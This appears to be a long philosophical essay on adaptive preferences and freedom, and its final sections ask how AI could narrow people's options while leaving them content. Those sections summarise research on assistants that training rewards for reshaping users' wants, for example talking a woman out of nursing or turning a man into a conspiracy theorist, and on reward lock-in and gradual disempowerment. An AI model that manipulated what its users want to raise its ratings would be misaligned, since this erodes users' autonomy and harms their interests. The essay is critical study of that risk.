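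The problem with Bruckner's test is how to define "examine". He concedes that some kinds of reflection are inadequate, because people can endorse preferences that contradict one another. But he thinks requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding. The less the test requires, the more easily someone can pass it because she has adapted too deeply to take the alternatives seriously.

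Ruth would also pass the test twice, since on reflection she would endorse her preference for the city at twenty and her preference for the village at thirty. Bruckner's test gives us a good reason not to dismiss what she wants now, but no reason to think that she is as well off as she would have been.

### The Stoic case for adapting

Breakey goes further and argues that adapting can be wise. He first separates several changes that philosophers tend to run together, which could all have happened to Ruth:

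- She still wants to study, but comes to believe that it is wrong for a woman.
- She still wants to study, but concludes that what she wants doesn't matter.
- She finds that wanting to study only makes her miserable, and stops wanting it.
- She decides, without evidence, that universities teach nothing worth knowing.
- She dwells on the faults of universities until she feels disgust at the thought of them, though underneath she still wants to go.

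Breakey defends adaptation only when a person stops wanting what makes her miserable. He calls this *Hellenistic adaptation*, after the period when the Stoics and Epicureans taught that it is a mistake to want what one can't have. It can be less deliberate than character planning. He argues that most of the women Sen and Nussbaum described had not changed their preferences in this way. Vasanti, for example, never stopped hating the beatings.

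According to Breakey, an unattainable want can make a person unhappy in several ways. The person is disappointed when she fails to get it, and anxious beforehand because she can't control the outcome. The want may be unpleasant in itself, like an itch, as Epicurus thought. She also spends time and effort on it that she could have spent on things she can get. The Stoic Epictetus argued that anyone who can give or refuse a person what she wants is her master, so she becomes freer by wanting less.

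Breakey argues that the Stoics worked hard at difficult things but found their satisfaction in doing them well rather than in succeeding, so their advice need not lead to a small and timid life. A Stoic Ruth could spend her evenings on mathematics without minding that she will never get a degree.

Moving to the village took Ruth from 8 to 3, and adapting then brought her up to 7. Breakey gives good reasons to welcome Ruth's adaptation, as long as she really can't leave, but they are not reasons to think that the move did her no harm.

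Adapting also has a disadvantage if she has misjudged her situation. If a road reaches the village when she is thirty, she won't take it, whereas a more frustrated woman would leave at once. Breakey accepts that people can adapt wrongly. He cites Epictetus's remark that girls of fourteen, flattered by men, begin to place all their hopes in looking attractive, and reads this as a mistake about how else they might be happy.

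He also limits what others may infer from an adapted preference. If it made sense for Ruth to stop wanting an education because she couldn't have one, her reason doesn't apply to a daughter who could. Her preference should count when we ask for her consent to something done to her, but not when a council decides whether the village needs a school. That seems right, although it leaves open what the council owes Ruth.

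### Is adaptation the problem?

Critics of desire-satisfaction theory often treat adaptive preferences as an exception, a case where getting what one wants isn't good. Dale Dorsey argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* that this is a mistake. He takes no position on whether the usual examples are problematic, but he claims that if they are, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive.

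We can see the appeal of this view by imagining that Ruth has a sister who moved to the village at the same time and had always wanted to live there. The sisters now have the same friends, work and preferences, but only Ruth adapted. If Ruth's life is going badly because she lacks knowledge, which is good for people, then so is her sister's. If the trouble is that Ruth believes lies about the city, her sister would be no better off if she believed them too. If the family had no right to move Ruth, they would have wronged her even if she had kept hating the village. In each case, something other than adaptation explains what is wrong.

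Some adaptive preferences also trouble nobody, as when Nussbaum gave up her childhood dream of opera.

If Dorsey is right, critics can't reject desire-satisfaction theory just by pointing out that Ruth's wants adapted. They need to argue that something is good for her whether or not she wants it, and they could make the same argument about her sister. Adaptation may still be a useful warning sign. If someone came to prefer the village because it was all she had, her preference is weaker evidence that it suits her than if she had chosen it over the city, but it isn't evidence that her life there is bad.

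Unlike her sister, Ruth once much preferred the city to the village, and that preference was never satisfied. This could matter to her well-being.

### The earlier self and the later one

Terlazzo argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for the person who now has it and bad for the person she was before. She makes the argument about *transformative experiences*, which change people's values so much that people can't fully judge the experiences in advance. Becoming a parent is the usual example, and ten years in a remote village could be another.

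Once the experience has changed Ruth, village life can be better for her than city life would now be. Judged by her adapted wants, village life rates a 7 and city life a 4. But if she had stayed in the city at twenty, finishing her studies and starting a career would have changed her too. Becoming the woman that life would have made her could have been better for her, as she was then. So Terlazzo can say that Ruth's family harmed her by taking her to the village, and that forcing her back to the city would harm her again.

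Terlazzo holds that both claims can be true on all of the most widely defended theories of well-being. Hedonists and desire theorists can easily accept both. Objective-list theorists can too, if some of the goods on their list require a person to take an interest in them. For example, Ruth would have gained knowledge and made friends in the city at twenty, but at thirty she might learn little from lectures and lose the friendships she has now.

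This is a better answer than choosing one row of the table and rejecting the other. It also explains why we might try hard to prevent a restriction but hesitate to reverse it by force after people have built their lives around it. It leaves open how to weigh one self's good against the other's when they conflict. Before the move, for instance, Ruth's family might have predicted that she would be glad of it by thirty. Her future gladness would be a real benefit, but it seems a poor reason to overrule her at twenty, particularly if a career would have left her just as glad.

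The answer also depends on whether the person had an earlier self with something to lose. A girl born in the village has no equivalent of the first row of Ruth's table. If she rates her life 7 and would have rated a city childhood 8, she might have been slightly better off in the city, but we can say so only by comparing how well two different sets of wants would have been satisfied. If the ratings were equal, a desire-satisfaction theorist would have no objection, and anyone who still thought she was missing something would need a list of things that are good for people whether or not they want them.

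## Does losing an option harm people who no longer want it?

Even if a contented girl who cannot leave her village is as well off as she would have been in the city, many people would say she is less free than a girl who could leave but never thinks of it. Whether they are right depends on whether people's desires affect how free they are.

### The contented slave

In a 1958 lecture, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin distinguished two kinds of liberty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty*, *negative* liberty is about how much people can do or be without interference from others, and *positive* liberty is about who or what controls how they live.

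Berlin at first described negative liberty as the absence of obstacles to what a person desires. He later saw that this was wrong, because it implied that a master could free a slave who wants to leave the plantation either by unlocking the gate or by getting him to stop wanting to leave. Berlin concluded that negative liberty depends on which doors are open to a person, whether or not he wants to go through them.

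Berlin's view is compatible with Epictetus's advice to become freer by wanting less, because Epictetus meant something closer to positive liberty. A slave who no longer wants to leave may have gained some control over himself, but he still isn't free to leave.

Berlin's argument is about freedom, not well-being, so it doesn't show that the contented slave is worse off than he would be if he could leave. To show that, we would have to argue that freedom is good for him even if he never uses it, or that he might want to use it one day.

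### Living at someone's discretion

In *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that Berlin should have gone further. Suppose a husband has the legal power to forbid his wife to take a job, and would use it. If she doesn't want a job, he never has to stop her, but Berlin would say that she isn't free to take one. Now suppose she does want a job, and flatters her husband until he agrees. Nobody is interfering with her, so on Berlin's view she has become free to work. Pettit finds this as hard to accept as the idea that the slave could free himself by wanting less. The wife can work only because her husband happens to be in a good mood. Pettit calls the husband's power over her *domination*, and thinks she is free only if he doesn't have it.

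This matters for adaptation because a dominated person may be content and never meet any interference. Pettit's example in *Just Freedom* (2014) is Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband dotes on her and lets her do almost anything she likes. If Nora had stayed happy, a researcher would have found no problem by surveying her satisfaction or by listing everything her husband had ever forbidden.

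The two halves of Pettit's argument are not quite parallel. The slave who stops wanting to leave changes only his own desires, whereas the wife who wins her husband over can now take the job. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend a negative view of liberty, also point out that she still can't take the job *and* speak her mind to her husband. They can therefore say, without appealing to domination, that she is less free than a woman who doesn't need permission. They disagree with Pettit about a wife whose husband would never interfere, whatever she said or did. Pettit thinks she is still unfree because her husband could change his mind. It seems more natural to say that she is free but insecure, though if his power lasts for decades, the insecurity may be reason enough to object to that power.

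### Counting options

If freedom depends on which doors are open, we need some way to compare one set of open doors with another. Economists have tried to find one by asking which principles any sensible comparison should satisfy. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three:

- All sets with only one option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
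- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- If we add the same new option to two sets, or remove the same option from both, the comparison between them stays the same.

Each principle looks harmless, but together they allow only one ranking, in which a set offers more freedom than another exactly when it has more options. With four ways of getting to work, for example, the first principle implies that {train} and {bicycle} offer the same freedom. Adding a car to both makes {train, car} equal to {bicycle, car}. Similarly, {car} equals {walking}, so adding a bicycle to both makes {bicycle, car} equal to {bicycle, walking}. Therefore {train, car} equals {bicycle, walking}, and any other two pairs are equal too. By the second principle, {train, car} offers more freedom than {train}, so adding a bicycle to both shows that three options offer more than two. The same reasoning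 extends to larger sets.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this way of judging freedom naive. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, traces the result mainly to the first principle. Even if we weaken the other two, we can only count options, count them up to some limit, or say that all sets are equally free. The first principle makes sense if we know nothing about the options, but we usually know a lot about them, for example that being able to work only as a teacher is not the same as being able to work only as a slave.

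If we measure freedom by counting people's options, adaptation can't distort the result, because the count doesn't depend on what people want. But by this measure, a village that loses its only school and gains a second brand of soap has lost no freedom.

Many people seem to think of freedom roughly this way. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare the health insurance plans of two otherwise identical men. Each plan let its holder choose from a short list of hospitals rated for their staff and comfort. The table shows how people responded when one plan had an extra hospital.

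| The extra hospital | Said it gave more freedom | Said it made the plan better |
|---|---|---|
| Better staff than the others, but less comfort | 75% | 60% |
| Worse in both respects than one already on the list | 68% | 25% |
| Very bad in both respects | 55% | 25% |

Hardly anyone would choose a hospital of the second or third kind, yet most people thought that having it on the list gave the man more freedom. Only a quarter thought it made his plan better, and 28% thought the very bad hospital made the plan worse. Across the whole survey, when people thought one plan gave more freedom but its best hospital was no better than the other plan's best, they judged it the better plan 48% of the time. They were judging for strangers, and having just answered a question about freedom may have made them take it more seriously. But their answers suggest that people commonly see a loss of freedom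 when someone loses an option he doesn't want, and less commonly think the loss makes him worse off.

### What Bob's preferences leave out

The obvious way to improve on counting options is to consider people's preferences. Economists usually do this by giving a set of options the same value as the best option in it, as in standard consumer theory.

This makes the ranking vulnerable to adaptation. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, gives the example of Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government closes the medical schools, and Bob comes to prefer farming. To compare his options before and after the ban, Costella uses a rule that Clemens Puppe and Yongsheng Xu proposed. Set A offers at least as much freedom as set B if

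#(E(A ∪ B) ∩ A) ≥ #(E(A ∪ B) ∩ B).

Here A ∪ B contains everything in either set, E picks out the options in it that matter for freedom, and # counts how many of those each set has. Suppose that only Bob's favourite matters. While he still wants to be a doctor, the ban reduces his options that matter from one to none. Once he prefers farming, he has one such option with or without the ban, so the ban has not reduced his freedom, which is Berlin's problem again.

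One remedy is to judge a person's freedom by the preferences he could reasonably have instead of the ones he has. It is reasonable to want to be a doctor, so the ban reduces Bob's freedom whatever he has come to want. But someone has to decide which preferences are reasonable, and Costella doubts that any definition would win general agreement.

Costella proposes a different test for whether an option matters. She takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon the idea that people express who they are through their choices, which they can do only if they could have chosen something else. A man who farms when he could have been a doctor expresses something about himself that he couldn't if he had no alternative. On her view, an option adds to this *self-expression* if Bob can compare it with his favourite, is not indifferent between the two, and doesn't think it worse in every respect he cares about.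 The option of being beaten to death would add nothing, because nothing he cares about gives him a reason to choose it.

Suppose Bob cares about helping people and about working outdoors. When he adapts, he gives more weight to working outdoors, but he still thinks doctors help people more, so medicine still counts.

| Careers open to Bob | Favourites, before he adapts | Favourites, after | Self-expressive options, before | Self-expressive options, after |
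|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and farming | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Farming only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

According to the last two columns, the ban deprives Bob of an option whether or not he has adapted. This solution is ingenious and doesn't require anyone to judge Bob's preferences, but it works only if he still sees something good about medicine. Costella argues that he would on all the main accounts of adaptive preference. She includes Elster's because she reads him as saying that people who adapt would still choose the lost option if they could have it. But people who would still choose it have hardly stopped wanting it. And if the fox cares only about taste and has convinced himself that the grapes are sour, he thinks they are worse in the only respect that matters to him.

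Costella accepts that her proposal doesn't cover people whose society has shaped everything they care about. Her example is a woman in a conservative society who thinks a miniskirt is worse than a long dress in every way. Costella allows that being able to wear a miniskirt might make this woman freer, but says it would not add to her self-expression. She treats this as a separate problem from adaptive preferences. But it is close to the problem that worried Nussbaum, and an account of freedom that can't deal with it leaves out many of the people who have adapted most.

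### The value of having options at all

Ian Carter argues in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) that freedom has value apart from the value of any particular thing a person is free to do. Similarly, a woman who loses a thousand pounds has lost something even if she can't name anything she would have bought with it. Part of Carter's reason, which he shares with the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that we don't know in advance which options will turn out to be important.

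If Carter is right, Bob loses something when the medical schools close, and the woman who would never wear a miniskirt loses something when that option is closed to her. Unlike Costella's proposal, this answers the question for people who have adapted completely. But the loss may be small and is easy to make up for. If having options in general is what matters, a government that closes the medical schools could compensate Bob by opening several other careers to him.

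The philosopher Charles Taylor had earlier mocked this way of thinking. Communist Albania banned religion but had few traffic lights, so on an ordinary day the law probably blocked fewer of an Albanian's actions than a Londoner's. Nobody would conclude that Albania was the freer country. Carter can fairly reply that freedom of worship also has a value of its own, beyond what it contributes to the total. But if an Albanian has lost all interest in religion, we need to appeal to something other than his wants or the number of his options to say how much freedom of worship is worth to him.

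### Tastes that may change

Carter's point about ignorance also applies to our own tastes. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) studied people who choose a set of options now and one option from it later. Someone may prefer having two options to having either one alone, but she would have no reason to if she already knew which she would pick. Kreps proved that, under certain conditions, such a person behaves as if she were unsure what she will want.

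Foster's example is Jill, a graduate who can't decide between engineering and teaching. In a version of the idea that the economist Kenneth Arrow developed, each taste she might have gets a probability, and a set A is worth

V(A) = p₁ × (value of the best option in A by taste 1) + p₂ × (value of the best option in A by taste 2) + …

Suppose there is a 70% chance Jill will prefer engineering and a 30% chance she will prefer teaching, and that her preferred career will be worth 10 to her and the other one 4. Engineering alone is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. Having both options is worth 10, so the chance to teach adds 1.8, although she will probably never use it.

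*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended Kreps's model to people who sometimes want fewer options, such as a dieter who would rather eat where there is no cake. Losing an option can benefit such people.

Of these approaches, flexibility gives the most practical reason to care about an option that nobody currently wants. But the reason weakens as people adapt. If Jill becomes certain that she will always prefer engineering, the chance to teach is worth nothing by this formula. Kreps's model also uses the person's own estimates of how likely she is to want each option later. Someone who has adapted thoroughly may see almost no chance of wanting anything else, and she may be wrong. Parents in the Indian villages that had never had a woman leader probably didn't expect to become more ambitious for their daughters.

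### An irreversible choice

Imagine an island whose harbour will silt up for good unless the islanders pay to dredge it. Dredging costs each of them 1. Nobody wants to leave at the moment, but if an islander comes to want a life on the mainland, being able to go will be worth 10 to her. If the chance of that is p, keeping the harbour open is worth

10p − 1

to each islander on average. This is positive if p is greater than one in ten. If p is 30%, the harbour is worth keeping, with an average gain of 2.

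Suppose the islanders could reopen the harbour later for 4 each, paid only by those who wanted to leave. Closing it now would then be worth 6p, and keeping it open would be better only if p were greater than one in four. The islanders should therefore be more reluctant to close the harbour if they can't reopen it.

But suppose young islanders come to want a life on the mainland only because they meet visitors, who arrive by boat. If the harbour closes, the visitors stop coming and nobody wants to leave. Twenty years later, the island's council reviews the closure by asking everyone whether they would like to live on the mainland, and they all say no. The council puts p = 0 into the formula and gets a loss of −1, so it concludes that closing the harbour made each islander better off by 1. Before the closure, the same formula gave an average loss of 2.

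The council calculated correctly, but it wrongly took the islanders' lack of interest to show what the harbour would have been worth. Closing the harbour caused that lack of interest. If boats had kept coming, about 30% of the islanders would have wanted to leave and been able to.

The council could reply that no islander has missed out, because the closure frustrates none of their wants. The philosopher Christoph Fehige has defended a view that supports this reply. He imagines painting a tree red and giving a woman called Kate a pill that makes her wish that tree were red. She gets what she wants, but it is hard to believe that this has done her any good. If satisfying a new want only brings a person back to where she would have been without that want, the harbour would have done the islanders no good either.

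That is convincing for the tree, which gives Kate nothing except the satisfaction of a pointless wish, but less convincing for an islander who would have met a visiting musician, discovered that she loved the cello and gone to the mainland to study it. Fehige's view also has the awkward consequence that the council could make the closure harmless by jamming the radio. If the islanders had gone on hearing about the mainland, some of them would have wanted to leave and been miserable, and closing the harbour would have harmed them. Someone who rejects the idea that a master can free his slave by removing the slave's desires should be just as suspicious of this one.

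Even someone who counts the closure as a loss can't measure that loss by asking the islanders what they want now. It would be better to use the estimate the council made before the harbour closed, or to find out how many people left a similar island that kept its harbour and whether they were glad they did.

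## How could AI close off options and leave people content?

The council accidentally changed what the islanders wanted when it closed their harbour, whereas an AI system might learn to change what people want because its training rewards it for doing so. Researchers have described several ways AI could leave people with fewer options and no wish for more. Some of these accounts rest on mathematical models and others on argument, and there is much less evidence from how people use AI.

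### Changing people to please them

Developers often train an AI system by scoring what it does and adjusting it to score higher. If the score measures how satisfied people are, the system can raise it by giving them more of what they want, or by getting them to want what they already have.

Suppose a woman hopes to retrain as a nurse, and each month an AI assistant can either help her apply or talk her out of it. Applying is slow and tiring, so she rates each month of help 5 out of 10. She rates the first month of discouragement 2, but then she loses interest in nursing, grows fonder of her present job, and rates every later month 8. Over a year, the totals are

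helping: 12 × 5 = 60

discouraging: 2 + 11 × 8 = 90.

A system that maximised the yearly total would discourage her. Every month of this would rate only a 2 by what she wanted at the start, but she might end the year grateful for the assistant's good sense.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, had already given the problem a general form. They write θₜ for what a person wants at step t, and allow the system's actions to change it. If the person scores each action by what she wants at the time, the total is

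R(a₀; θ₀) + R(a₁; θ₁) + R(a₂; θ₂) + …

where R(aₜ; θₜ) is how someone with wants θₜ rates the action aₜ. In their example, the system can show a man conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He rates the first showing −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later showing 100. If leaving him alone scores 0, the conspiracy theories win over any period longer than two steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks have roughly this kind of score, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

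This result concerns what such training would reward, and doesn't show that any system in use has learned to behave this way. Scoring over a shorter period would help the would-be nurse, because in a single month helping her scores 5 and discouraging her scores 2. But Carroll and colleagues found that short periods can encourage other kinds of influence.

The woman can also still apply next year, so she hasn't lost the option yet. But if AI assistants talked thousands of people out of nursing, the local college might close its nursing course for lack of applicants, and hardly anyone would object.

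### Holding people to what they used to want

Scoring the assistant by what the person wanted at the start would remove its incentive to talk the woman out of nursing, but would also give it no incentive to let her change her mind. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a man who approves of his own unhealthy ways of thinking when he begins therapy with a chatbot. A chatbot trained on those preferences could keep encouraging that thinking, even if he would otherwise have come to question it. They call this *reward lock-in*.

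Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled what might happen if everybody had a personal assistant of roughly this kind. In the simplest version, V stands for a person's values, M for her assistant's estimate of them, and E for the values that would best suit her circumstances. At each step,

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M).

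She learns from experience at the rate w, which moves her towards E. Meanwhile, the assistant draws her towards its record of her past values with strength α, and it updates that record at the rate λ. (The full model adds the influence of friends and some random exploration.)

If her circumstances change at a steady pace, she ends up trailing them by (α + λ)/(λw) steps. The table uses the model's default values of w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1.

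| Strength of the assistant's pull (α) | Steps she trails her circumstances | Steps the assistant trails her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.1 (default) | 40 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 10 |

The last column explains what Tomašev and colleagues call a *trust trap*. They assume that people use an assistant less when it fits them badly. But the assistant fits its user equally well however strongly it influences them, so someone who has fallen far behind has no more reason to distrust it than someone who is keeping up.

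They also simulated 1,000 people and their assistants. After a sudden change in circumstances, people took longer to recover when the pull was stronger, especially if the assistants were slow to update. In one run, a group with a weak pull (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, while a group with a strong pull (α = 0.5) stayed badly adapted and kept using its assistants heavily.

The effect is larger if institutions follow people's values. The pace of change in the whole society is then

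v / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)),

where v is the pace that outside forces alone would produce and κ is how strongly institutions respond to what people value. If κ equals w, society moves at half the outside pace with no pull from assistants, a third with the default pull, and a seventh when α is 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues call this *double stagnation*.

These results depend on the assumption that assistants pull people towards the values they held in the past. Experiments have shown that AI systems can change people's opinions, in one case weakening belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months, but this is different from keeping people to opinions they already hold.

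The model also supports weaker conclusions about lock-in than its vocabulary suggests. Under the same equations, people and their assistants eventually catch up if circumstances stop changing. The run with the strong pull ended 120 steps after the sudden change, so the group that seemed trapped may only have needed more time. People who lag also do badly on the model's measure of utility, which Tomašev and colleagues say we can read as happiness, so they are slow to adjust rather than content with too little.

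### Becoming unnecessary

Neither of these mechanisms takes power away from people directly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over society as a whole without any AI system trying to seize it.

"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need them. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of national income, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. If AI systems became better and cheaper than people at almost every job, firms that kept human staff would lose out to firms that didn't, and less of the money would go to workers. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens think. AI systems would also produce more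 of the culture that shapes people's opinions, and the companies behind them could use their growing wealth to influence laws. People might try to use politics to protect their jobs, or culture to protect their politics, but they would be losing influence over the economy, politics and culture at the same time.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *absolute disempowerment*, people cannot afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off, perhaps through shares or government payments, but lose their say over what the economy is for. Only relative disempowerment is likely to leave people content. Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment could plausibly end in human extinction, so they are not predicting that everyone will be comfortable.

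This argument depends largely on how governments behave when they don't need their people. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, cite countries that live on oil revenue, which have often neglected their citizens despite great wealth. Norway is an exception, though it was already a democracy when it found oil. Pensioners also keep plenty of political influence without working, but they have children who work, and workers expect to become pensioners themselves.

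*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the mechanisms in such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while employers still needed many human workers, those workers would keep some bargaining power. The assumption is plausible, though, and it seems more doubtful that people would become powerless once their work was no longer needed.

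People could also lose something as a group through choices that make sense for each of them. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) uses game theory to analyse when people check work they hand over to AI. Suppose each reporter in a newsroom saves an hour a day by not checking AI summaries. One unchecked summary does little harm, but if nobody checks, the reporters can no longer rely on one another's articles, and no one gains much by checking alone. Hila calls this *sociotechnical lock-in*, though the pattern could still shift under different conditions, for instance if the editor made checking compulsory.

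Hila also draws on the political theorist Langdon Winner, who used the term *reverse adaptation* for cases where people change their goals to suit the technology they have. This is close to adaptive preference, except that people adapt to a technology rather than to deprivation. For example, a school might start using AI to mark essays and end up valuing the kinds of essay that AI marks well.

### Would people notice?

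Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that people may not notice a cultural loss as they would notice losing a job, because they judge their culture by standards they learned from it. If AI systems gradually changed those standards, people might think they had simply changed their minds. Sahoo suggests that this could happen as AI systems produce more of the stories and music people enjoy, select what reaches them, and replace the friends and teachers they talk to when working out what they believe.

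Sahoo's case study is "Sydney", an erratic persona that Microsoft's chatbot adopted in 2023. Reports about Sydney likely became training material for later systems, and researchers could get other companies' chatbots to behave similarly. This is an example of culture passing between AI systems, but the paper offers no data on people's values, so it doesn't show that anyone came to want something different.

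The claim that cultural change conceals itself is also too strong. People often criticise the culture they grew up in, and many complain about social media while using it every day. The claim is more convincing for changes that take several generations, because by then nobody remembers the older standards. Even then, a lack of complaints would be poor evidence of capture, because people also don't complain about changes that are good for them.

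### What 1.5 million conversations show

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for early signs of such problems in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, AI models rather than people rated the conversations on a scale from none to severe. In a test, more than 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of a human's, although that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

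The study defines people as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. A transcript seldom shows what someone values, so the study mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, for example when a user asks Claude to decide who is right in a quarrel. It counted disempowerment as *actualized* only if the user gave some sign of it, such as acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude drafted.

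| What the models found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that the user had made value judgements not their own | None detected |

Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer than severe potential to distort beliefs, but each still occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In the worst cases, Claude agreed with users who believed they were victims of organised surveillance. Other users sent romantic messages that Claude had written and then said things like "it wasn't me".

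Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were lower than average where users had acted against their values, but this is unsurprising because the models identified these cases partly by signs of regret.

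Anyone who relied on the ratings would therefore have missed many of the problems, much as Sen feared that surveys of happiness would miss deprivation. If developers trained assistants directly on such ratings, they might reward the behaviour that caused the problems. Sharma and colleagues tested this using 360 invented prompts and a model that Anthropic had trained to judge which responses are better. Choosing the responses this model rated highest neither increased nor reduced disempowering answers by much, which suggests that training with it would not strongly encourage such answers but would not prevent them either.

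The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, because different people may be leaving ratings, or they may feel comfortable discussing different things.

None of this shows that AI has lastingly changed what anyone wants. The study did not follow users from one conversation to the next. The category closest to an adaptive preference is taking on value judgements that are not one's own, and no cases were detected in the main sample. But the method could detect a case only if the user gave some sign of it in the conversation, and someone who had fully adapted would have no regret to express. The study also did not compare these users with people who took the same problems to friends, who also sometimes confirm false beliefs and draft bad messages. Other companies' assistants may behave differently,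 and Anthropic has since released newer models.

The study can't provide evidence of lock-in either, because its definition of situational disempowerment deliberately excludes how many options people have. Under that definition, a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values is not disempowered, even if he will never leave his cell.

### Neither a tyrant nor poverty

In the best-known cases of adaptation, the wrongdoer is easy to identify. Jayamma's employer paid her less than men for heavier work, and Vasanti's husband beat her. But if an assistant talks its user out of nursing because of how engineers set its score, perhaps no one wanted her to stay where she was. Elster thought that rulers could benefit from contentment they had done nothing to produce, and AI companies might benefit in the same way. The companies might also be more to blame than those rulers. Hila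 cites the philosopher Joseph Heath's warning that companies have far greater resources for exploiting people's weaknesses than individuals have for resisting.

If nobody has been unjust to the user, her preference has no autonomy deficit of the kind Enoch describes. We could still apply Terlazzo's test by asking whether she had other valuable ways of life that she could imagine taking up. We could also ask, as Pettigrew does, how much room she had to make up her own mind.

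Material plenty would also remove a warning sign, the dissatisfaction that surveys usually find among poor people. Germans who became poor stayed dissatisfied for as long as their poverty lasted, and people in poor countries rate their lives low on the ladder. In a prosperous society run largely by AI, people might rate their lives highly because they had good food, health care and entertainment, even though they had no say in where society was going.

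Nora in *A Doll's House* is a closer comparison than Jayamma, since she is comfortable, indulged and dependent on somebody else's goodwill. But Nora walks out at the end of the play, into a society that her husband doesn't control. Jayamma could at least see what the men earned. If AI changed everyone's expectations together, there might be nowhere else to go and no better-treated group to compare oneself with. (Whether people in that position would be worse off is a further question.)

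### Limits on how an assistant may change its user

Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping a gradual loss of human influence. The more detailed proposals deal with how one assistant may influence one person.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing wants an AI system should serve. Each way could either reward influence the person would not want or make the system too cautious to be useful. One rule allows an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing when judged by every set of wants the person might come to have. An assistant that followed this rule could hardly help the woman apply for nursing, because if she lost interest she would think the applications had been a waste of time.

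Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence what people want and propose five limits on how they do it:

- *Inner coherence*: the system should not set a person's immediate wants against her goals and values.
- *Reflective endorsement*: looking back at the end, she should approve of how things went.
- *Bounded influence*: the system should not change her preferences too much or too fast, compared with how they would have developed otherwise.
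- *Epistemic integrity*: it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

These limits would rule out much of what worries Carroll and colleagues. An assistant could not turn a man into a conspiracy theorist, for instance, because that would make his beliefs less accurate. But several of the limits work least well against adaptation. Kanwal and Tran judge endorsement by the person's final preferences, so the woman who has lost interest in nursing would probably endorse what happened to her. Bruckner's test for adaptive preferences had the same weakness.

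Bounded influence might protect her, since she would have gone on wanting to be a nurse if the assistant had left her alone. It would do less for a woman who grew up believing that women should eat last. She would go on believing it if left alone, so an assistant that helped her question that belief could exceed the limit on its influence. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of not intervening is insufficient where people's existing preferences reflect harms such as discrimination.

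The requirement to keep options open would give the least protection to people who had adapted most completely. Once the islanders had all lost interest in the mainland, a system could be very sure that they didn't want to leave, and would have little reason to keep the harbour open. Kanwal and Tran could strengthen the requirement by making the system keep important options open even when it is sure that people don't want them, but then somebody would have to decide which options are important.

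Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers consider users' long-term outcomes instead of relying on immediate ratings, and that assistants check in with people from time to time. These measures would help someone who regrets a message the next morning, but not someone who no longer remembers wanting anything else and so has no regret to report.

### Recording reasons as well as wants

Edelman and colleagues think the problem starts with how AI systems represent what people care about. A ranking of options doesn't record why a person prefers one to another, so a considered value looks the same as an addiction or a response to social pressure. They propose *thick models of value*, which would also represent a person's reasons and how her values support one another. If a user said she wanted to live healthily, an assistant using such a model might find out that she cares about having energy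 and enjoying exercise, instead of just trying to improve her test results.

Such a model could help distinguish a change of mind from a drift. One test that Edelman and colleagues describe is whether a new value corrects an error or omission in the old one. Suppose an assistant has recorded that the woman wanted to be a nurse because she likes caring for people and finds her present job lonely. If she drops the idea although neither reason has changed, the assistant could point this out. Eftekhari's car buyer is a similar case, since her commute, which was her reason for caring about fuel economy, had not changed.

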